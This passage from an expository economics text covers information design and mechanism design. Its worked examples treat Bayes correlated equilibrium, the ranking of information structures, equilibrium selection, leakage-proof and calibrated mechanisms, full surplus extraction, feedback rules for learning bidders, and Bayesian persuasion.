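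The last column gives the limit for someone who wants to prevent sales. A buyer whose inspector said "good" will refuse only if the goods she is told to refuse are worth no more than 6 on average. A policy can meet this condition by telling her to refuse all Low goods and half of the High ones that the inspector called "good". She still buys the other half, which is 0.4 of all High goods.

An inspector who is right at most two times in three changes nothing, because even a "good" report would not lead the buyer to pay 6. Bergemann and Morris observe that in this example a participant's own information restricts the designer only if it is accurate enough to make her act differently after different signals.

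These figures assume that the seller knows what the buyer's inspector said and can tailor the advice to it. If the seller cannot see the inspector's report, the 0.30 falls to 0.125. To sell every High good, the seller's message about High goods must convince even a buyer who has heard "poor", so at most one Low good in eight can receive the same message. The seller must send a different message about the other Low goods, which reveals that they are Low. Asking the buyer what her inspector said does not help, because a buyer who had heard "good" would claim to have heard "poor" to get the more discriminating advice. Bergemann and Morris prove that asking never helps when there is one participant with two actions and there are two possible states, although it can help with more states or participants.

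Advice can also become impossible when the mediator has to ask for private information. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study competing firms that report private information to a mediator, who then recommends a price to each. Every firm wants its rivals to charge more, so it is tempted to send whatever report achieves this. The mediator can offset the temptation only by rewarding other reports with better information about what rivals will do. This never works if the private information is about costs. A high-cost firm wants a high price for itself, but it has a smaller markup and so gains less from rivals' high prices. If the information is about demand, it works only when the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Whenever sharing information could raise the firms' total profit, they earn strictly less with a mediator who has to ask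 than with one who already knows everything, the benchmark given by Bayes correlated equilibrium.

### More knowledge, fewer reachable outcomes

The buyer's reachable set never grows as her own inspector improves. In their longer 2016 paper, Bergemann and Morris prove that one information structure ranks at least as high as another exactly when its reachable set is contained in the other's in every game. This ranking is the Blackwell order for one participant and *individual sufficiency* for several.

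A policy π is individually sufficient for π′ if we can draw both lists of messages together, m from π and m′ from π′, in such a way that for every participant i,

Pr(m′_i|m, ω) = γ_i(m′_i|m_i).

Given participant i's old message, neither the state nor the others' old messages help to predict her new one. Individual and coordinated garblings both satisfy this condition, but it is weaker than either because it restricts each participant's garbling separately and allows their errors to be related, even in a way that depends on the state.

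When the inspector gives the two partners coded words, neither partner can learn anything about the quality from one word alone, although the two words together reveal it. Silence is therefore individually sufficient for the coded words, and the coded words are also individually sufficient for silence. Bergemann and Morris note that individual sufficiency neither implies nor follows from a ranking of what the participants know jointly. Two information structures are individually sufficient for each other exactly when they lead to the same beliefs about the state, the same beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) uses the same order to compare information across a family of games and requires the ranking to hold in each.

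One half of the theorem follows from the averaging argument for garblings. Suppose π is individually sufficient for π′ and an outcome is reachable when participants start with messages from π. If they start with messages from π′ instead, the designer can draw messages from π conditional on the state and the messages from π′, then send the recommendations that would have gone with the drawn messages. By the same averaging as before, nobody gains by disobeying, so the outcome is still reachable. Conversely, if π is not individually sufficient for π′, some game has an outcome that is reachable when participants start with π but not when they start with π′.

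The certifier who finds proof of half of all High goods and the inspector who is right with probability 0.7 illustrate the converse, since neither is more informative than the other. At a price of 6, the seller can sell every High good and 45% of Low ones to a buyer with the inspector, but at most 25% of Low ones to a buyer with the certifier. At a price of 4, the seller can sell more to the buyer with the certifier. An uncertified good is worth exactly 4, so she may buy everything, while a buyer with the inspector will buy at most 90% of Low goods if she buys every High one.

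This explains why better information does not always help in games. It lets people tie their actions more closely to the state and to each other's actions, which makes more outcomes feasible. It also gives them more opportunities to deviate, which adds incentive constraints. In common-interest games, only the gain in feasibility matters. Under Bayes correlated equilibrium, the designer can supply any information the participants lack, so only the added constraints matter. In most games both effects are present, and either can be larger.

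### A ceiling on what participants know

Bayes correlated equilibrium sets a minimum on what participants know but no maximum, so some of the outcomes it allows would require implausibly good information. *Robust Predictions with Bounded Information* (Brooks, Du and Haberman, 2024) studies what happens when an analyst adds a maximum. An outcome is *feasible* if some strategies, optimal or not, can produce it with the available information. Every equilibrium outcome is both feasible and obedient, and the paper examines when every feasible and obedient outcome is also an equilibrium outcome.

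If the buyer has exactly one known source, a feasible pair that satisfies h ≥ 2l may not be an equilibrium outcome. At a price of 6, a buyer who reads the report of a 0.8 inspector buys after "good" and refuses after "poor", which gives the pair (0.8, 0.2). If she also bought after two in every seven "poor" reports, she would buy 6/7 of High goods and 3/7 of Low ones. This pair is feasible and satisfies h ≥ 2l, but it is not an equilibrium outcome because she would see each "poor" report and refuse to buy.

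The pair becomes possible if we know only that her information is no better than the inspector's. Someone could read the report for her, apply the same rule and tell her only "buy" or "refuse".

| What is known about the buyer's information | Corners of the set of possible pairs (High, Low) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) |
| At least as good as the 0.8 inspector | (0.4, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.3) |
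| No better than the 0.8 inspector | (0, 0), (0.8, 0.2), (0.86, 0.43) |
| Exactly the 0.8 inspector | (0.8, 0.2) only |

Brooks and colleagues prove that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the feasible and obedient ones, in every game, if and only if the set of information structures is *individual garbling complete*. A set that contains every individual garbling of its members qualifies. A smaller set also qualifies if each missing garbling is a faithful reproduction, in Gossner's sense, of a structure in the set. For example, the set may omit silence if it contains the coded words. A partner who ignores her word loses nothing as long as the other ignores hers, so the two can always behave as if they had heard nothing.

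Limits on how closely the participants' actions can depend on the state, such as a cap on mutual information (a standard measure of statistical dependence), also lead to this kind of restriction. An analyst can therefore add the cap to the obedience inequalities without listing the information structures.

### Equilibria that the recommendations add

The recommendation principle concerns one equilibrium at a time and does not determine which other equilibria the new policy might allow. Bergemann and Morris point out that it assumes the designer can choose which equilibrium the participants play. Averaging over merged messages preserves the wanted equilibrium, but it can also create equilibria that the fuller messages ruled out.

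Whitmeyer constructs a game in which this always happens. Each of two people has two buttons, and a fair coin toss for each decides which button is her target. Another toss gives one of them a steady role and the other a matching role. The steady person gets 0 for pressing her target and −1 for pressing the other button, whatever her partner does. The matching person's payoff depends on both choices:

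| Matching person presses | Partner presses own target | Partner presses other button |
|---|---|---|
| Own target | 0 | −2 |
| Other button | −1 | 1 |

Let the designer's payoff be 10 if both press their targets, 4 if both miss and 1 if only one hits.

Suppose the designer tells each person only which button to press, and always names the target. Neither then knows her role. Averaged over the two roles, each gets 0 if both follow the advice, 0 if both do the opposite, and −1 if only one follows it. Both following the advice is an equilibrium, and so is both doing the opposite. In the opposite equilibrium, someone who switched to her target would gain 1 in the steady role but lose 3 in the matching role, so she does not switch. In a third equilibrium, each follows the advice half the time, and the designer also gets 4 on average.

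Suppose the designer also announces the roles. The steady person presses her target because nothing her partner does could make the other button better for her. The matching person can predict this, so she presses her own target too. In the only equilibrium, both press their targets, and the designer is guaranteed 10.

The bare recommendations are an individual garbling of the fuller messages, and nobody's behaviour depends on the omitted part, so the good equilibrium survives by the theorem. A different set of recommendations would not help. Each person can receive only two messages, and if both people are always to hit their targets, those messages must reveal the targets and cannot also convey the roles.

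Whether this matters depends on how the designer judges a policy with several equilibria. Whitmeyer allows any continuous rule that assigns the set of equilibrium payoffs a value between the worst and the best. A designer who averages the worst and best payoffs would value the bare recommendations at 7 and the fuller messages at 10. He proves that recommendations are enough in every game with an unknown state if and only if the designer judges each policy by its best equilibrium. Under any other rule, the designer values some set of payoffs below its best member. Whitmeyer extends the example to more buttons arranged in a circle, so that the recommendations lead to exactly that set while announcing the roles leaves only the best payoff.

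The result is less severe when there is no unknown state and messages serve only to coordinate. Participants can always ignore such messages, so no policy can remove the equilibria that the game has without them. A designer who expects the worst therefore cannot do better than the worst of these equilibria, and simple recommendations can achieve that much. A designer who expects either the worst or the best loses nothing by using recommendations, but one who weights the best and worst equilibria equally may still lose something.

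Ray (2002), in *Multiple Equilibrium Problem and Non-Canonical Correlation Devices*, studied this problem earlier for games without an unknown state. Whitmeyer builds on one of Ray's games, which we can describe with the two drivers at the bridge, now with different payoffs. Each driver gets 4/3 if both go and 5 if both wait. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Waiting is better for a driver who thinks the other will go with probability above 3/4, and going is better if that probability is below 3/4.

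A mediator recommends that both drivers go with probability 1/8, that only the northbound driver go with probability 7/16, and that only the southbound driver go with probability 7/16. Obedience is an equilibrium, and each driver gets about 4.10 on average. But it is also an equilibrium for both drivers to do the opposite of every recommendation. A driver told to go then believes that the other will go with probability 7/9. She waits, because waiting is better whenever that probability is above 3/4. A driver told to wait knows that the other will wait, so she goes. Each driver gets about 4.56 on average, so both have good reason to prefer disobedience.

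Ray proposes devices that send more messages than there are actions. In one of them, when the plan is for only the southbound driver to go, the mediator openly tells both drivers so about a third of the time and otherwise gives the usual private recommendations. If both obey, the outcome is as before. If they try to do the opposite, a southbound driver told privately to go now believes that the other will go with probability 33/47, or about 0.70. This is below 3/4, so she goes, and disobedience by both is no longer an equilibrium. In every equilibrium with this device, both drivers wait at most one time in sixteen, compared with one in eight when they both disobeyed. The equilibria the drivers could have reached without a mediator remain.

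### Designing for the worst equilibrium

A designer who expects the participants to settle on the worst equilibrium needs messages that make the desired behaviour the only sensible choice, often by a chain of reasoning from one person to the next. Bergemann and Morris give an example with two firms that each decide whether to invest. Suppose, for instance, that conditions are good with probability 0.1. In good conditions, a firm that invests earns 0.5 whatever the other does. In bad conditions, it earns 0.5 if the other firm also invests and loses 1 if it invests alone. Firm 1 knows the conditions and Firm 2 does not.

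If the designer can count on the best equilibrium, it does not need to disclose anything, because there is an equilibrium without disclosure in which both firms always invest. But there is also one in which Firm 2 never invests and Firm 1 invests only in good conditions.

To rule that out, the designer can draw a step number. In good conditions, the step is always 1. In bad conditions, the designer draws step 2 with overall probability just under 0.05, step 3 with just under 0.025, and so on, roughly halving each time, and otherwise draws no step. Firm 1 learns which of the groups {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, ... contains the step, and Firm 2 learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4}, ... contains it. If no step was drawn, both firms learn that.

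At step 1, Firm 1 invests regardless of what it expects Firm 2 to do. When Firm 2 hears "1 or 2", it thinks step 1 is slightly more than twice as likely as step 2. It therefore expects Firm 1 to invest with probability above 2/3, which is enough to make investing worthwhile. When Firm 1 hears "2 or 3", the same reasoning about Firm 2 leads it to invest. The argument continues up the steps, so both firms invest whenever there is a step, which happens with probability close to 0.2. Arguments that Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris published in 1997 imply that no policy can guarantee more. A single public announcement can achieve about 0.15.

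If the designer replaced all these messages with the word "invest", the chain of reasoning would no longer hold. Firm 2 would think good conditions only about as likely as bad ones. It would then refuse if it expected Firm 1 to invest only in good conditions, and Firm 1, expecting Firm 2 to refuse, would invest only in good conditions.

In such problems, the designer has to manage what people believe about each other's beliefs, which a list of recommended actions leaves out. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020), in *On Information Design in Games*, describe which combinations of beliefs a designer can create and what the best ones look like. Their method works whether the designer expects the best equilibrium, the worst or something else, and they use it to solve an investment game in which the firms play the worst equilibrium.

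A designer may also be unsure what participants learn from other sources. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, propose that the designer first find the policies that do best when both the outside information and the choice of equilibrium are as unfavourable as possible, then pick from these the one that does best if her own guess about the situation is right. Brooks and Du (2024), in *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms*, apply a similar standard to mechanisms, judging each by its worst result over all information structures and equilibria.

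A designer who controls payments as well as messages can sometimes remove unwanted equilibria directly. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that replacing an arbitrary mechanism with one in which participants are asked to report their private information truthfully can also add bad equilibria. If participants' types are independent, each person's payoff depends only on her own type, and money enters payoffs additively, the designer can add payments that average to zero for each participant when the others report truthfully. These payments don't change incentives in the truthful equilibrium, but if they are large enough, they eliminate every other equilibrium. If nothing limits the size of the payments, the designer can get as close as she likes to her payoff from the original mechanism.

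## Truthful mechanisms when participants learn more

In a truthful mechanism that everybody joins, participants join and tell the truth whatever message they receive, so the mechanism meets the constant-behaviour condition. If it works under one disclosure policy, it also works under any policy that garbles everyone's messages, either individually or with shared randomness.

The outcome may depend on the hidden state in any way, as long as the rule that maps reports and the state to outcomes and payments stays fixed. The messages may be public, private or correlated. If they are about the state alone, the designer could produce them from full disclosure by a coordinated garbling.

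In an example from Doval and Smolin, a seller offers a good to a buyer who values it at either 1/2 or 1. Only the buyer knows which. The state is the level of demand, low or high with equal probability, and only the seller knows it. The buyer has the lower value with probability 2/3 when demand is low and 1/3 when it is high. Suppose the seller charges 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, and asks the buyer for her value instead of showing her a price. A buyer who reports 1 gets the good at either price, and a buyer who reports 1/2 gets it only when the price is 1/2.

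A buyer who knows the level of demand has no reason to lie, so by the averaging argument neither does a buyer who doesn't know it. If her value is 1/2 and she reports 1, she risks paying 1 for a good worth 1/2 to her. If her value is 1 and she reports 1/2, she only gives up the chance to buy the good at a price of 1, which would gain her nothing.

### Prices that take the whole surplus

Now suppose the seller gives every buyer the good and charges nothing when demand is low and 3/2 when it is high. Each buyer agrees before she knows whether demand is high or low. She can partly infer demand from her own value, since a buyer with a high value is more likely to be facing high demand.

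| Buyer's value | Probability she gives to high demand | Price she expects | Gain if she knows nothing more | Gain if she knows demand is low | Gain if she knows demand is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |

Each type expects to gain zero, so both are willing to join. The seller earns 3/4 on average, which is the good's average value to buyers. With prices of 1/2 and 1, the seller earns only 7/12.

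If the seller publishes the level of demand, nobody buys when demand is high and everybody takes the free good when demand is low, so revenue falls from 3/4 to 0. The participation constraint fails because it held only on average. The buyer still has no reason to lie, because the outcome does not depend on the buyer's report.

Even an imperfect report about demand can break this mechanism. Suppose the seller publishes one that is right three times in four. After "high", both types refuse. After "low", both accept, but the seller collects 3/2 only when the report is wrong, so average revenue is 3/16. A seller who expects some information to get out has to leave the buyers some surplus. At a high-demand price of 1.3, the seller earns 0.65 on average, and both types keep joining as long as the report is right no more than five times in nine.

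The prices 0 and 3/2 are the solution to two equations, one for each type:

2/3 × p_L + 1/3 × p_H = 1/2

1/3 × p_L + 2/3 × p_H = 1.

The equations have a solution because the two types have different beliefs about demand. In effect, the buyer pays for the good by taking a bet on demand. The bet costs more in expectation to the high-value buyer, who thinks high demand is more likely.

*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) works out this idea for auctions. The seller has no private information, but each bidder knows something about the others, and the seller can make each bidder bet on the others' reports.

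Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and their values match two times in three. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so honest bidding is best whatever the other does. A bidder with value 1 gains 1/2 if her rival's value is 1/2, so she expects to gain 1/6. A bidder with value 1/2 gains nothing. The seller adds a side payment: each bidder receives 1/6 if her rival bids 1/2 and pays 1/3 if her rival bids 1. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect her side payment, so both still bid honestly. The side payment averages zero for a bidder with value 1/2. A bidder with value 1 expects to pay 1/6, which equals her expected gain from the auction. The seller therefore earns 5/6 on average, the full expected value of the item to whoever values it more.

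A bidder who learns before joining that her rival's value is 1 stays out, because she would pay 1/3 and gain nothing from the auction. Bidders in this auction would still bid honestly whatever they learned, but some disclosures keep them from joining.

Bets like these exist for every type if no type's beliefs about the others are a mixture of other types' beliefs. With a fixed, finite number of types, nearly every pattern of beliefs meets this condition. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, attribute this to the set of priors that earlier work considered. Suppose some buyers value the good at 1 but have the same beliefs about demand as the buyers who value it at 1/2. No bet can separate the two groups, so at prices of 0 and 3/2 the buyers with value 1 would expect to pay 1/2 and keep a surplus of 1/2. Mixing even a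 small share of such buyers into any other population leaves buyers with some surplus. Heifetz and Neeman prove that full extraction generically fails if the set of possible priors includes such mixtures.

Bets also work only if participants can bear the losses. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or their losses are limited.

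### When using the mechanism reveals the state

A designer who relies on participants' ignorance must be able to keep them ignorant. A seller who charges 0 or 3/2 every day while demand stays the same cannot do this, because a buyer who has paid 3/2 once never comes back. Doval and Smolin therefore ask which mechanisms still work once participants have learned everything they can from repeated use.

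By trying different reports and watching the results, a participant can learn her *menu*, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes she would get from each report. A mechanism is *calibrated* if joining and telling the truth are still best for every type after she learns her true menu. The designer may let the menus depend on both the state and a random draw, made once and then fixed, so that a menu need not reveal the state exactly. The menus reveal nothing about the state only if they have the same distribution in every state. The more the menus depend on the state, the more participants learn from them, and the more constraints the designer has to satisfy.

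For *private values*, where participants' payoffs depend on their own types and outcomes but not on the state, Doval and Smolin prove that the designer can do no better than full transparency. The best calibrated mechanism gives the designer the same payoff as running, in each state, the mechanism that would be best if everybody knew that state. Because the state does not affect a participant's payoff, she needs only her menu to compare reports. Every menu the designer uses must therefore be truthful and acceptable by itself, so the designer could have offered it openly in that state. Hiding the state relaxes no constraint, and the designer may as well choose the best menu for each state.

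In the demand example, the seller does best by charging 1/2 or 1 according to demand, for an average of 7/12, and can no longer use bets to take the whole surplus. Doval and Smolin point out that calibration in effect gives buyers a right to withdraw after seeing the terms, and that Haberman and Jagadeesan showed in 2025 that such rights defeat schemes of this kind.

If the state matters to the buyer, learning from use can make her lie as well as leave, and full transparency may no longer be best. In another example, a good comes in one of two styles, left or right, with equal probability. A third of buyers value the left style at 1 and the right at 2, a third value both at 2, and a third value the left at 3 and the right at 1. The seller offers two contracts. In the cheaper one, the buyer pays 1 whatever the style but gets the good only if it is the right-hand style. In the other, she pays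 2 and always gets the good. Buyers who do not know the style choose as the seller intends. The first group takes the cheaper contract and the others pay 2, so the seller earns 5/3 on average.

Buyers who learn that the style is right all want the cheap contract. If they learn that it is left, the first group refuses to pay 1 for nothing. Under the best calibrated mechanism, when the style is left, the seller says so half the time and charges 2. In all other cases the seller says nothing and charges 5/3. A buyer who hears nothing believes the style is right with probability 2/3. At that belief the first and third groups both value the good at 5/3, so everybody buys. The seller earns about 1.58 on average, less than 5/3 but more than the 4/3 available under full disclosure.

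In a two-stage mechanism, the designer first discloses something about the state, then offers a menu that depends on the disclosure but not on the state itself. Doval and Smolin prove that with one participant, calibrated mechanisms and truthful, acceptable two-stage mechanisms lead to the same set of outcomes. To convert a calibrated mechanism into a two-stage one, the designer tells the participant her menu in the first stage. Once she knows it, her outcome reveals nothing more about the state. To convert the other way, the designer runs the two-stage mechanism but lets her learn only the menu. Different disclosures may lead to the same menu, in which case she learns less than the first stage would have told her, but her constraints still hold by the preservation result.

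With several participants, every calibrated mechanism has a two-stage counterpart in which the designer privately informs each participant. Some two-stage mechanisms have no calibrated counterpart, however, because they disclose less than repeated use would reveal. A participant may hold the same belief when facing several menus. She may be willing to report truthfully on average over them, but lie or refuse to participate once she knows which one she faces.

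The designer does just as well when participants learn more if the mechanism it would choose for uninformed participants is already truthful and acceptable to them in every state. For example, an advertising platform knows how often people click on each advertiser's ads. Doval and Smolin give conditions under which the platform can publish these rates before its auction and meet its objective as well as if it had kept them secret.

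Calibration describes the end point of learning but not the process. To justify this simplification, Doval and Smolin analyse one participant who plays the same mechanism for ever. The state stays fixed, and she draws a new type each period. She sees her outcomes but not her payoffs, and cares only about her long-run average payoff. Such play can produce exactly the long-run outcome frequencies that truthful, acceptable two-stage mechanisms produce. She may not learn her whole menu, because trying some reports may never be worthwhile, but she learns enough to earn the same average payoff as if she had known it from the start. The result depends on her patience. Someone who expected to use the mechanism only twice might not experiment, and the designer could then keep more of the state hidden.

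A designer who remembers past reports has more power, though not over what the participant learns. Suppose the designer wants to give a free good only when the participant's value is high, and high and low values are equally likely. In a single period, the participant would always claim a high value. Over many periods, the designer can check that the participant claims a high value half the time. The participant can then get the good in a low-value period only by giving it up in a high-value one, which makes her worse off. The designer only needs to deter lies that leave the frequencies of reports unchanged, and can punish a refusal to take part by excluding the participant for good. If payments are possible, a designer with a memory can bring about only the same allocations in each state as one who repeats a fixed mechanism.

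### When participants see each other's moves

Participants can also learn about each other through channels the designer does not control, as when a bidder in a first-price auction sees a rival's bid before choosing her own. Häfner and colleagues ask which mechanisms work no matter which of the others' moves participants see.

The leaks follow a ranking of the participants. When several people move at the same time, each sees the moves of everyone ranked below her before making her own. The participants may be unsure about the ranking or have private hints about it, and the designer cannot write rules that depend on it. An equilibrium is *leakage-proof* if, under every such pattern of leaks, the game still has an equilibrium in which everyone acts as she would have without leaks, at every point that this play can reach.

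If a mechanism asks everyone to report truthfully and simultaneously, a participant who sees the others' reports learns their types. Truth-telling is therefore leakage-proof only if it is best for every combination of the others' types. A one-shot mechanism in which truth-telling is best only on average over those types fails once a participant can see the others' reports.

A leakage-proof equilibrium is enough for a designer who wants the same result whatever leaks. Häfner and colleagues prove a converse. If a game has an equilibrium under every pattern of leaks, and each type's expected payoff is the same in all of these equilibria, then the game has a leakage-proof equilibrium with those payoffs after the branches that nobody reaches are removed.

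The proof uses very rare leaks. With a small probability, one participant chosen at random sees everyone else's simultaneous moves and knows that she does, while the others see nothing. As this probability shrinks, the behaviour of those who see nothing approaches some way of playing the game without leaks. The leaked moves must be useless against this behaviour, because otherwise the participant who sees them could earn more than her fixed payoff, which contradicts the assumption that each type's payoff is the same whether or not she sees a leak.

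The proof works only if payoffs do not depend on the leaks, and the seller's goals do not always guarantee this. In one example, two bidders each value an item at 1 with probability 4/5 and at 5 otherwise, and they play rock, paper, scissors for priority before they bid. A bidder who sees her rival's throw wins priority, but the item still always goes to someone who values it most, and average revenue is 9/5 regardless of who sees what. A bidder with value 5 expects a gain of 1.6 if neither sees the other's throw, 3.2 if she sees her rival's, and nothing if her rival sees hers. The auction is therefore efficient and maximizes revenue under every leak, but it is not leakage-proof.

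The problem does not arise if the designer wants a particular outcome, including payments, for each combination of types, because the outcome fixes everyone's payoffs. It also does not arise for a seller who has settled who gets the item in each case, including ties, and wants to maximize revenue under every leak, because the seller must then give each type only the smallest gain that keeps that type truthful and willing to participate.

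A second-price auction is leakage-proof because honest bidding is best whatever the others bid, but a first-price auction may not be. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Without leaks, this is strategically the same as a first-price auction, because each bidder in effect chooses the price at which she will accept. With leaks, the two are no longer equivalent, because the seller in a Dutch auction can ask one bidder at a time whether she accepts the current price, so there are no simultaneous moves to observe.

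In the earlier first-price auction, the bidders had values of 80 and 50 out of a possible 100, and the second bidder won because she saw the first's bid of 40. In the Dutch auction, they plan to accept at 40 and 25. When the price reaches 41, the second bidder knows only that her rival has not yet accepted, so the rival's value is below about 82. Accepting now would gain her 9 for certain. Waiting until 25 gains her 25 with probability 50/82, or about 15 on average, so she waits and loses the item to her rival, who values it more.

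The Dutch auction's equilibrium is not ex post, however. If the second bidder learned that her rival's value was 80, she would accept at 41. Seeing her rival's moves doesn't help her in this way, because the decisive move comes too late to be useful. An ex post equilibrium can also fail to be leakage-proof, as random play in rock, paper, scissors shows.

Posterior equilibrium, an older notion introduced by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont in 1987, comes closer. It requires that everyone's message still be a best reply after she has seen all the messages and updated her beliefs about the types behind them. This is less demanding than ex post equilibrium when messages reveal only part of a type. But it applies to games in which everyone moves once. If bidders in a Dutch auction had to choose their acceptance prices in advance, a bidder would want to change hers after seeing her rival's.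 Häfner and colleagues adapt the idea to games with several stages. In a *sequential posterior equilibrium*, each participant's plan for the rest of the game must be best given all past moves and the others' current moves, but not their future ones.

An equilibrium is leakage-proof exactly when it is a sequential posterior equilibrium. The proof that every leakage-proof equilibrium is a sequential posterior equilibrium uses leaks that show one participant everything. The converse uses the averaging argument, since whatever a participant sees under some other pattern of leaks is a coarser version of seeing everything. A designer therefore only needs to check a mechanism against the most revealing leaks.

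Being leakage-proof is also less restrictive than making truth a dominant strategy, so it can allow a seller to earn more. Suppose a seller has two identical units to sell to two bidders. Each bidder is equally likely to have one of three pairs of values for a first and a second unit: (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3). The best mechanism that is truthful on average over the other bidder's type earns 191/45, or about 4.24, while the best one in which truth is a dominant strategy earns 38/9, or about 4.22. Häfner and colleagues reach the higher figure with four public questions. They ask the first bidder and then the second whether she has the highest type, and then ask each in turn whether she has the middle type, skipping anyone who has already said yes. The bidders never move at the same time, so nothing can leak. This works for two bidders, two units and three types that rank in the same order for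 both units, but it can fail with a fourth type, a third bidder or a third unit.

### Feedback for bidders that learn by trial and error

All these results assume that participants understand the rules and reason about each other. But many bidders in online markets are now algorithms that estimate each action's payoff from experience. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, prove that such bidders may fail to learn a dominant strategy, including truthful reporting, if they get too little feedback.

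In their main example, two players each have $2 and can keep it or put it in a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is shared equally. With a factor of 1.8, a player who invests $2 gets back only $1.80 of it, so keeping the money is the dominant strategy. Simple learning algorithms that try a random action one time in ten still spend much of their time investing. Each updates its estimate of an action's payoff mainly when it takes that action. While both are keeping their money, their estimates for investing mostly date from periods when the other player was investing too, so investing looks better than it is and both return to it. If the two start from the same estimates, the analysis guarantees that they settle on keeping their money only if they choose at random about two-thirds of the time.

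The problem disappears if an algorithm can work out the payoff every other action would have given in the same round. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such an algorithm learns the dominant strategy, provided that the other players never entirely stop trying any of their actions. A designer can let algorithms work out these payoffs by telling each participant something about the others' reports after every round.

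Here a feedback rule is a partition of the others' possible reports, and the participant learns only which group the actual reports fall into. The rule must let her work out the outcome of every report she could have made. One rule is *more private* than another if its groups are unions of the other's groups. This is the Blackwell order restricted to rules without randomness, because merging groups is a garbling. The least private rule reveals all the reports, and the most private reveals only the participant's menu, which is the list of outcomes she could have had given what the others reported.

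For a single item in a second-price auction, the menu is just the lowest bid that would have won, and Google already sends this figure to bidders in its display-advertising auctions. With two advertising slots, the menu has two prices. Suppose one slot brings 100 clicks and the other 80, and three bidders value a click at 9, 7 and 4. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules charge each winner the value that the other bidders lose because she takes part, so the top bidder pays 80 × 4 + 20 × 7 = 460 and the next pays 320. The losing bidder only needs to know the bids of 9 and 7. An algorithm can use them to work out that the smaller slot would have cost her 560 for clicks worth 320 to her, and the larger one 740 for clicks worth 400, so bidding 4 was right.

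Participants who understand a mechanism in which truth-telling is dominant need no feedback, and telling them less never makes them lie. The argument that less disclosure preserves an equilibrium does not extend to learning algorithms, because it assumes participants already play best replies, which an algorithm may never learn to do. The menu is the least feedback that lets an algorithm calculate the payoff of every report. Being able to calculate these payoffs is only a sufficient condition for learning to tell the truth, so some algorithms may need less feedback.

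## Bayesian persuasion combined with mechanism design

A seller who can commit to any disclosure policy will want the one that earns the most. *Bayesian persuasion* is the study of this problem when the rules are fixed and a sender chooses what a receiver learns before acting. Kamenica and Gentzkow solved it with a method that requires little more than a graph when there are two states. In later work, the designer also chooses the prices and the allocation.

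### The best policy at a fixed price

At a price of 6, the buyer buys if the probability of High, μ, is at least 2/3. The seller's revenue v(μ) is therefore 0 below 2/3 and 6 from there on. (This assumes that she buys when she is indifferent. If she didn't, the seller could make the good news very slightly stronger.)

The seller can bring about any posteriors that average to the prior. If a policy leads to two posteriors, the seller's average revenue is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between the corresponding points on the graph of v. The seller chooses the posteriors that make this height as large as possible. The largest height at each prior gives the *concave closure* of v, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v.

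In the buyer's case, the concave closure rises linearly from 0 at μ = 0 to 6 at μ = 2/3 and then stays at 6. At the prior of 1/2 it equals 4.5. The optimal posteriors are the endpoints of the rising segment, 0 and 2/3, and since they must average to 1/2, they occur with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. This policy recommends every High good and half of the Low ones, and it gives one corner of the buyer's reachable set.

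| Disclosure at a price of 6 | Share of goods sold | Seller's revenue | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Best for the seller | 3/4 | 4.5 | 0 |

Compared with full disclosure, the seller gains 1.5 and the buyer loses 1. She still gains 2 on each High good, but she now loses 4 on half of the Low ones, so she breaks even on average. Total surplus rises by 0.5 because each extra Low good sold is worth 2 to her and costs the seller nothing. If each good cost the seller 3, he would still gain from persuasion, but the extra sales would reduce total surplus.

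Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this solution hold more generally. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is right, as the buyer is when she refuses a good. When she takes any other action while unsure of the state, she is typically indifferent between that action and another. If the buyer strictly preferred to buy, the seller could recommend a few more Low goods and she would still buy. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor's best investigation leads the judge to convict 60% of all defendants, even though she knows both figures.

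With many states, the graph has too many dimensions to draw. When the sender's payoff depends only on the expected state, one shortcut is to plot the payoff against that expectation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this graph correctly shows whether persuasion helps the sender but can overstate how much. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the receiver names its expected value, and the sender earns the square of the number she names. The concave closure on this graph has height 1, as if the receiver could always end up certain that the state is −1 or 1. But the state is 0 a third of the time, so the best policy, full disclosure, earns only 2/3.

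The seller's revenue of 4.5 also depends on commitment. Without it, a seller who already knows the quality and can prove it will prove that every High good is High. The buyer then takes silence to mean Low, and revenue falls to 3. Commitment matters much less when the informed person has nothing to gain from full disclosure. For example, a buyer who proves to a monopolist exactly what a good is worth to her lets the monopolist charge that amount. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, prove that in such settings, under two further conditions, voluntary disclosure of evidence has equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to any that a committed policy could achieve.

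### When the seller also sets the price

A seller who could choose the price would lower it from 6 to 5. For a price P between 5 and 8, the same method gives a best revenue of 3P/(P − 2), which is 4.5 at a price of 6 and 5 at a price of 5. At 5, the seller earns the good's whole expected value without disclosing anything.

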